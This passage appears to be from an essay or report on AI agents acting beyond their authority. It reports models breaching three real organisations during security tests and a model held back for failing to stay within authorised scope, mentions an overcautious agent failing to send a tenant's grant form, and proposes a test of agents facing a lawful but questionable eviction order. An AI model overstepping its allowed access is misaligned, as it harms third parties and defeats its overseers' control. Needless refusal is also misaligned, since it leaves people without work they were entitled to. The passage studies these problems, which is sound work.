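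Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches show that testing an agent can harm third parties. Anthropic could authorise its models to attack practice targets, but only the three organisations could authorise access to their systems. It is unclear from the disclosure how far the models misread their authority, because the people who set up the tests had also made a mistake.

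In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A leading company therefore treated overreach as one reason to hold back a product. The test results are also some evidence that more capable models won't stop overreaching without further work.

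Incidents like these can't show how common the problem is, because nobody counts the jobs that went well. They also overrepresent errors that people notice. A deleted database makes the news, but an overcautious agent's failure to send a grant form probably won't, even if the tenant loses his home.

### Authorised acts that an agent should question

The tests described here barely address the third question. Yang and colleagues made their authorised tasks harmless, so the right response is always to complete them. Zhang and colleagues varied how harmful an act was, but only for unauthorised acts. In Pochampally's test, "refuse" was the students' majority choice only once. The unlawful debt notices in Serdar and Mertayak's test come closest to addressing the question, because an agent is instructed to send them but ought not to. However, the evidence in that test includes an official finding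 of illegality, whereas the landlady's notice is lawful.

A tester could adapt the method of matched pairs. In both versions, a landlady instructs the software to serve notice on every tenant in arrears, but in one the file shows that a tenant is on holiday, and in the other that he is in hospital. The software has the same authority in both, so any change in its behaviour would be a response to the reasons for and against serving the notice.

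The answers would be hard to score because people disagree about when a landlady may evict a sick tenant. Pochampally's three students often disagreed even about calendars and files. The tester could avoid some of this by checking whether the software tells the landlady about the hospital before it sends the notice, and whether it then truthfully reports what it did. Software could pass this test whether or not it judged the notice to be wrong.
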